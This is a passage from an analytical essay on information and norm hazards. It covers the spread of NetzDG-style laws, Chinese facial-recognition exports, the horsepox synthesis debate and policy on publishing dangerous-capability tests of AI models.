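Two governments can independently pass similar laws because they face the same problem. Griffin's *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* draws on the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's account of how governments were enlisting internet companies to control what their users say. Balkin published it in 2014, three years before NetzDG. Governments everywhere faced the same few companies, which were easier to find and fine than millions of anonymous users. Australia's 2019 law also had an obvious local cause, since it followed a massacre at two mosques in New Zealand by an Australian who broadcast the attack online.

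To see how researchers try to remove the effect of a shared cause, suppose that 20 governments follow the first builder's affairs closely and 20 others hardly hear of them. The table shows how many in each group build a similar system in the two years before the precedent and the two years after it.

| Governments | Build in the two years before | Build in the two years after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that follow the first builder closely | 1 | 7 |
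| 20 that hardly hear of it | 1 | 4 |

The first group built six more systems after the precedent than before it. Governments that hardly knew of the precedent also built three more, so something else was encouraging both groups. The precedent therefore accounts for about three of the first group's seven later systems, which is the difference between the two increases. This assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, but they might not have, because governments that follow each other closely often have similar politics and problems.

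Timing is the easiest test of whether a government copied a precedent. A system that a government began to plan before the precedent, like Cambodia's, cannot have originated from it, although the precedent may have affected later drafts. Speed is harder to interpret. Twelve days is very little time to write a bill, so Russia's haste suggests that its drafters had wanted one for a while, had been following the German draft, which had been public since the spring, or both.

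**Text reuse** shows that the drafters of one law had seen another. Researchers can use computers to search thousands of bills for long runs of shared words, after removing standard legal phrases. This works well within one language but less well across several, where numbers such as thresholds and fines may be the best evidence of copying. It also can't distinguish a government that took the idea from one that had already decided on the policy and copied the wording for convenience. Georgia's second and third foreign-agent laws show this problem, because the government copied the American text most closely after it had already made its aims clear.

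Researchers can compare pairs of governments to test whether they copy some governments more than others. In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), Volden did this with American states and their children's health insurance programmes. States tended to copy those that had succeeded in insuring more poor children, as we would expect if they were learning from each other's results. They also tended to copy states that resembled them.

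Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, identified a problem with this method. Suppose 30 of 50 states already have a policy, and another adopts it for its own reasons. It now resembles those 30 more closely, so a careless analyst would count 30 possible cases of imitation. Boehmke's solution is to compare only pairs in which the first state still has something to copy from the second. Counting the countries whose laws have come to resemble NetzDG can overstate imitation in the same way, because laws of that kind were becoming popular anyway.

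Justitia's reports were not designed to pass these tests. Mchangama and his co-authors looked for similar laws and then for links to Germany, and did not count governments that knew about NetzDG but passed no similar law. There is also no natural comparison group, because every government heard about the law. Their count therefore can't show how much NetzDG raised the chance that a government would pass such a law.

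Mchangama and Fiss acknowledged that several of the countries with laws resembling Germany's NetzDG already had draconian restrictions and "could have tightened laws and regulations irrespective of the NetzDG". Vietnam's 2018 law supports this. It set a 24-hour deadline for removing content and prohibited a much wider range of speech than the German law, and as far as they found, Vietnam did not mention Germany when passing it. Turkey was already blocking several hundred thousand websites when it used the German law as a starting point for its own.

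NetzDG therefore probably influenced the form of the laws in Russia, Venezuela and Turkey and made them easier to defend, but had less effect on whether these countries restricted speech at all. Russia's threshold, deadline and fines would probably have been different without NetzDG. It is unknown how much the comparison reduced criticism abroad, but it may not have been much, given how quickly human rights groups condemned the Russian bill as a copy. The precedent probably had the most influence on governments that had fewer restrictions to begin with and cared more about what Germany did, such as Austria's and France's. These were also the governments that were later stopped by their own courts or the EU's.

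### China's exports of facial recognition

A government that wants a surveillance system can also buy one. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) covers 1,636 deals in which companies sold AI technology to buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies accounted for 201 of the deals that involved facial recognition, and American companies for 128.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China. Researchers found no such bias in these countries' imports of other advanced technologies from China, or of AI from the United States, which suggests that they don't simply buy more of everything from China. These countries were also especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political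 institutions.

The timing suggests that these governments wanted to control protest. It doesn't show that the technology made them more autocratic, since a government that is already becoming more repressive may buy cameras as part of that change. Counting deals also gives a small trial in one airport the same weight as a national network.

An earlier study by the same four researchers, *AI-tocracy* (2023), helps explain China's strength in this market. Local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more facial recognition, and these purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software, including for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. China's domestic surveillance therefore helped create the products that foreign governments could buy.

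A precedent gives a later builder information, but the builder still has to find its own engineers, cameras and software. A sale supplies the equipment, often with training and maintenance, so it can make a system possible in a country that could never have built one. In the inequality for building, a sale raises the chance of success and perhaps lowers the cost, even if the buyer never doubted that facial recognition works. The seller can also refuse a customer, whereas a government that sets a precedent cannot control who learns from it.

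The precedent and the sale often arrive together, because a company that sells surveillance equipment will naturally show foreign officials the cities that already use it. A buyer may then learn from the Chinese police how to organise a control room, which gives it a template, and hear that crime has fallen, which raises the value it expects from the system. Trade figures cannot separate these effects. A better test would compare governments that had seen the same Chinese system and differed only in whether they could buy it, for example because an export ban or a lack of credit stopped some of them. If those that could not buy it went on to build their own systems, the precedent would have mattered without the sale.

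## What builders and publishers can do, and what each response costs

A government can choose whether and when to build a database, how much to reveal about it, how much publicity to seek, and what limits to accept in public, but it can't control who learns from the database. A scientist with a dangerous result faces similar choices.

| Response | Hazards it limits most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
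| Not building, or building later | All of them, until someone else builds | Lost benefits, and perhaps a worse precedent from someone else |
| Hiding that the system exists or works | Idea, attention and norm hazards, until someone exposes it | No public scrutiny |
| Hiding only the details | Data hazard | Slower defences and fewer independent checks |
| Avoiding publicity | Attention hazard | Defenders may not notice either |
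| Displaying limits and reasons | Norm hazard | More attention to the system |

### Building later or not at all

A government that never builds a database sets no precedent, but it gives up whatever good the database would have done. The protection ends as soon as another government builds one. If that government is less careful, later builders will have a worse example to copy.

Bostrom's argument that a leader in weapons technology may gain by moving slowly depends partly on how far ahead of its rivals it can get and still keep its secrets. He suggests the limit may be about one generation of weapons beyond the enemy's level. Weapons may also reach a point where further improvement is very hard, so everyone else can catch up with the leader. For deterrence, the hydrogen bomb may be close to that point.

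Suppose the leader has four more generations of weapons to invent, and leaks keep its rival one generation behind. If the leader introduces a generation every five years, it runs out of improvements after 20 years, compared with 40 years if it introduces one every ten. Its lead is one generation at either pace, but the slower pace makes the lead last twice as long and postpones the most destructive weapons.

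Bostrom also notes that a leader might choose speed, accepting that its discoveries will leak and making new ones steadily enough to stay a few steps ahead. In the example, this is the better policy if the rival could produce a generation every six years by its own research. The rival would then overtake the slow leader in year 18, but the fast leader would stay ahead until it ran out of improvements.

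A government usually has less to lose by waiting than a military power does, because it doesn't need a better database than its neighbour's to be safe from that neighbour. Waiting gives foreign parliaments and courts time to set rules for such databases, but if they don't set any, it only postpones the harm.

### Secrecy and low publicity

Hiding a system's details does little to reduce idea hazard, because the news that it works is enough to create the hazard. Secrecy can also hinder people developing defenses against misuse. Scientists withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin because they believed no antitoxin existed, but *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that this severely restricted the number of laboratories that could develop one. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the toxin's novelty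 and its resistance to existing antitoxins, so the secrecy had probably prolonged a false alarm.

To limit idea hazard, a builder has to hide that the system works. A national database is hard to hide because thousands of officials use it. The builder can more easily hide how useful the police find it, which may be what other governments most want to know. But that secrecy would also hide a failure, which might have discouraged other governments from building one.

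A builder can reduce attention hazard without keeping anything secret, for example by publishing an audit without a press conference. But campaigners abroad may then miss the audit, and they will find it harder to raise money or win votes for protection against a system few people have heard of.

Publishers have choices between full release and silence. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several, such as releasing a weaker version, waiting until someone else publishes the same thing, or giving access only to vetted people. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users read out particular phrases, which made it harder to clone a voice without the speaker's consent. These measures control a tool better than they control what people learn from its existence. Researchers who hold back also lose ground to others who don't, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem.

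Secrecy conflicts most with the response to norm hazard, because builders cannot show the public the safeguards on a secret system. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' telephone calls. Judges had authorised the programme and limited how the agency could search the records, but their court sat in secret, so the public heard about the collection before it heard about the limits. Any government accused of spying on its citizens could now reply that the United States had done the same in secret.

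Suppose that openly building a database with good safeguards would cause 10 units of harm through copying abroad, while a secret database would cause 25 units if exposed and none otherwise. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent a year, the chance within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and the expected harm from secrecy is about 16 units. Secrecy causes more expected harm than openness once the cumulative chance of exposure passes 10 ÷ 25 = 40 per cent, which happens in the fifth year.

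### Limits that a bad copy would lack

Bostrom observes that when the danger lies in partial information, the best response may be to provide more. He is discussing other hazards, but the point also applies well to norm hazard. A minister who cites a foreign database as a precedent would usually prefer that the audience not hear about the warrants.

The first builder can make that omission harder. Its parliament can state in the law why the database is acceptable and set conditions on its use. For example, the police might lose access whenever the auditor's post is vacant, or after five years unless parliament votes to renew the law. The government can publish how many searches were made and how many warrants judges refused. A foreign judge could then name the condition that a copy lacks. The first builder's officials can also say publicly that the copy isn't comparable.

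None of this forces anyone to copy the safeguards, and governments that imitated Germany's NetzDG mostly left them out. But it can still affect a close decision. The government that values its database at 3 and would lose 6 from sanctions goes ahead when citing a precedent cuts the chance of sanctions to 0.45, because its expected loss from them is then 6 × 0.45 = 2.7. If critics can point to the missing limits and raise that chance to 0.52, the expected loss becomes 6 × 0.52 = 3.12, which is 0.12 more than the database is worth, and the cabinet blocks the plan.

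Publicising a database's limits also draws attention to the database. A builder therefore has to judge whether it is more worried about giving the idea to governments that have never considered one or giving an excuse to governments that already want one. Once the database is well known, extra attention does little harm, so the limits are worth publicising.

### The synthesis of horsepox virus

In March 2017 the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine from horsepox, a virus widely thought to be extinct. Tonix had funded the virologist David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta to make the virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a significant human disease, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories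 officially hold the smallpox virus. *PLOS One* published the horsepox paper in January 2018, after other journals had rejected it.

Evans did the work partly to settle an argument. He sat on a World Health Organization committee that reviews smallpox research and, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, had told the WHO for years that such a synthesis was possible. Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn* quotes his conclusion that "the world just needs to accept the fact that you can do this" and work out how to deal with it. Axios' *Scientists piece together extinct poxvirus* (2017) reports his argument that someone would have made a poxvirus eventually. Other virologists agreed that the result was unsurprising.

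There is some tension in this defence, because Evans had little to prove if everyone who mattered already knew that the synthesis was possible. If some people still needed convincing, his demonstration could also convince someone who wanted to do harm. The best reply is probably that the doubters were health officials, and that anyone skilled enough to misuse the method already knew it could work. That may be true of virologists, but the person who decides to fund a weapon need not be a virologist.

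Noyce and Evans (2018) answered their critics more fully in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They accepted that the work was relevant to smallpox, but said that talented scientists didn't need a blueprint and that the task was still too hard for most other people. They had obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They argued that attempts to oppose technological advances have failed for centuries, so governments should regulate the products and educate people about the risks. Canada, for example, makes it a crime to possess the smallpox virus.

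A committee of *PLOS* editors and outside experts had unanimously supported publishing the horsepox paper. It concluded that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks, and that the paper gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". In *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research* (Pandora Report, 2018), the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz called this misleading because the paper explained how the team had overcome several obstacles.

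Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected to the precedent. The researchers saw a benefit in showing that the synthesis could be done. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that nobody should accept this as a reason, since it could justify many other dangerous experiments in which scientists create a new pandemic risk to show that the risk exists. He proposed a norm against such work unless it has a clear benefit and has passed a special review. Koblentz similarly worried, according to ContagionLive's *Synthesizing Biological Threats A Small Leap From Horsepox to Smallpox*, that the experiment would make synthesising viruses of this family seem normal.

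The critics' case against the claimed benefits was strong. Koblentz (2018) pointed out in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that safer smallpox vaccines already existed and that the American government, the only buyer large enough to support a new one, had said it didn't want one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also had a sample of horsepox and, according to Inglesby, said it would have shared it. The vaccine research could therefore have gone ahead without setting the precedent.

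They had a weaker case on how much the horsepox paper helped anyone make smallpox. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said that it contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. But DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of people. Thiel (2018) thought in *Synthetic viruses* that the horsepox paper made no major difference to the likelihood that smallpox would return. But he was hardly neutral, because he had been the paper's academic editor, as Coyne (2018) notes in *Horsepox*.

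*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) applied Bostrom's concept to the dispute. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thought that people familiar with synthetic biology already knew such viruses could be made, but that news articles had spelled out the implications for everyone else. That is an attention hazard for people who knew the science but had not considered its misuse, and an idea hazard for people who hadn't known this was possible. He suggested that the researchers could have tested the vaccine and published the results without mentioning where the virus came from, or made a virus of similar size that had no deadly relative. Leaving out the virus's origin would have had a scientific drawback, because other researchers need that information to judge whether to trust the results.

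*Science* had reported the synthesis in July 2017, six months before the paper appeared. The synthesis was therefore already public when *PLOS One* made its decision, which concerned little more than data hazard. Inglesby also thought journals were a poor last defence, since only one has to accept a paper for it to be published. If five journals each independently had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a paper, the chance of all five rejecting it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. He and Esvelt wanted experts to review such experiments before they began.

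Evans's experiment had largely escaped this kind of review. American rules on research with dangerous uses covered only institutions that took federal money, and Tonix had taken none. Noyce and Evans say they informed the WHO of their research interests, while Inglesby says the WHO's smallpox committee learned of the work only after they had finished it. Both could be true if they told the WHO about their interests without describing the particular experiment, which an early review would have had to cover.

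Two years after the paper, the same company was involved in synthesising another virus of the family. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had a headline that continued "Nobody seems to care". We would expect this silence if Inglesby's and Koblentz's fears about norms were right. But people may have been unconcerned because the second virus, vaccinia, is the basis of existing smallpox vaccines, so making it gave nobody access to something rare, and because the method was no longer news.

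Both sides supported controlling access to the materials for dangerous viruses, which doesn't depend on keeping anyone ignorant. Noyce and Evans wanted better ways to intercept those materials, and Esvelt wanted every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders. He estimated that governments could make screened DNA much cheaper than unscreened DNA for about $500 million a year. Export controls on surveillance equipment would work in a similar way, by keeping cameras and software from a government that would misuse them, even if it already has the idea.

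### Publishing tests of dangerous AI abilities

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone obtain a weapon. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommended such tests but warned that the results could themselves be hazardous. Evidence that a model can do something new might lead others to invest in weapons, cyberattacks or "methods for digital oppression of citizens". The researchers compared this with the atomic bomb and, like Wiener, said that its most valuable secret was that it could be built.

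They also described several data hazards. Someone could train a model on the test questions, or use the testers' techniques to bring out hidden abilities in a similar model. Researchers who train a dangerous model to study it may need very tight security.

Another danger is that if a developer shares its results before releasing a model, rivals may learn that they are falling behind and cut their own safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues therefore sketched a policy that treats alignment problems and dangerous abilities differently. Developers would promptly tell each other about important alignment problems, in which a model tends to use its abilities in harmful ways, but would describe the model's training only in outline unless others needed more detail to avoid the problem. For dangerous abilities, they would report only that a model had passed a threshold, set high enough to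 reveal little, and would wait until deployment to share more. This division is sensible because other developers would mostly use news of a fault to avoid it, but may try to match a dangerous ability they hear about.

Even a bare report that a model has passed a threshold reveals that the ability exists. Shevlane and colleagues accepted some of this risk because regulators, auditors and other developers can't respond to dangers they don't know about. They also recommended engaging demonstrations for policymakers and the public, but a vivid demonstration can easily create an attention hazard.

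Developers now commonly publish a summary of these tests when they release a model, which is close to the 2023 advice. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but lets them withhold parts to protect trade secrets or public safety. Withholding those parts limits data hazard but not idea hazard. The summaries probably add little idea hazard among leading developers if they already expect each other's models to reach such abilities, and more among governments and criminals who follow the field less closely. Waiting until release to publish can also leave outsiders less time to prepare for a powerful model's abilities, since its developer may use it internally for months beforehand.

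### The case against restriction

In *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that openness makes a democracy stronger on balance, even though adversaries also learn from it. By openness he meant public access to the information needed for public decisions. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, he believed that the long-term costs of secrecy in military technology outweigh its benefits, even when secrecy is tempting in the short term. He still accepted some secrets, such as submarine positions.

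Bostrom quotes Kantrowitz, who argues that institutions keep too many secrets because people gain status from access to classified information. For many of them, this access is "the chief source of their power", so they see publication as a threat. Bostrom adds that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. A police force with a useless database could hide its results by calling them an idea hazard, and nobody outside could tell whether the force was being honest.

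Publishers have interests too. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) argues that scientific journals are geared toward publication and often don't understand the security risks. Bostrom expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields, and suggests that a society worried about dangerous knowledge should let less biased outsiders help decide what to study. The *PLOS* committee included outside experts, but it never published its deliberations, so its critics could not see how it had weighed the risks. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restriction can also concentrate power in the few groups that keep access, and can alarm the public by making an advance seem more threatening than it is.

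Bostrom also uses norm hazard to argue against restriction, suggesting that it may provide the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are "precious yet fragile", and people may weaken them by allowing themselves convenient exceptions. A journal that withholds a virology paper for good reasons gives a ministry an example to cite when it withholds an embarrassing audit. The comparison could persuade people even though it would be a poor one.

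This argument has the same structure as Inglesby's but reaches the opposite conclusion. He feared that publishing the horsepox work would weaken a norm of restraint, while Bostrom's defender of free inquiry fears that withholding such work would weaken a norm of openness. The idea of norm hazard isn't enough to choose between them, because the answer depends on which norm is more fragile and which would be worse to lose. The conflict is less severe if people can see where an exception ends. A journal that withholds a result can still publish the rule it applied, who made the decision, and when they will review it. A ministry that hid its audit without disclosing these things would then find it harder to cite the journal as a precedent. Bostrom doesn't say whether uncompromising openness is right, and thinks the question is hard to settle.

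He is clearer that the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may so far exceed its harms that, even after counting every hazard, society still does too little to gather and spread it. A builder who treats every possible imitator as a threat will also withhold the work from those who would use it well. Smoking restrictions and children's health insurance spread across the United States by the same routes a surveillance system might take.

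Suppose that publicising a well-designed database would lead ten governments to copy it. Eight would use it well, producing 5 units of benefit each, and two would abuse it, doing 15 units of harm each. Publicity would then have a net benefit of 40 − 30 = 10. If seven used it well and three abused it, the result would be 35 − 45 = −10, and silence would be better. But if the first builder could persuade one of those three to copy the safeguards as well and use the database properly, the net benefit would again be 10.
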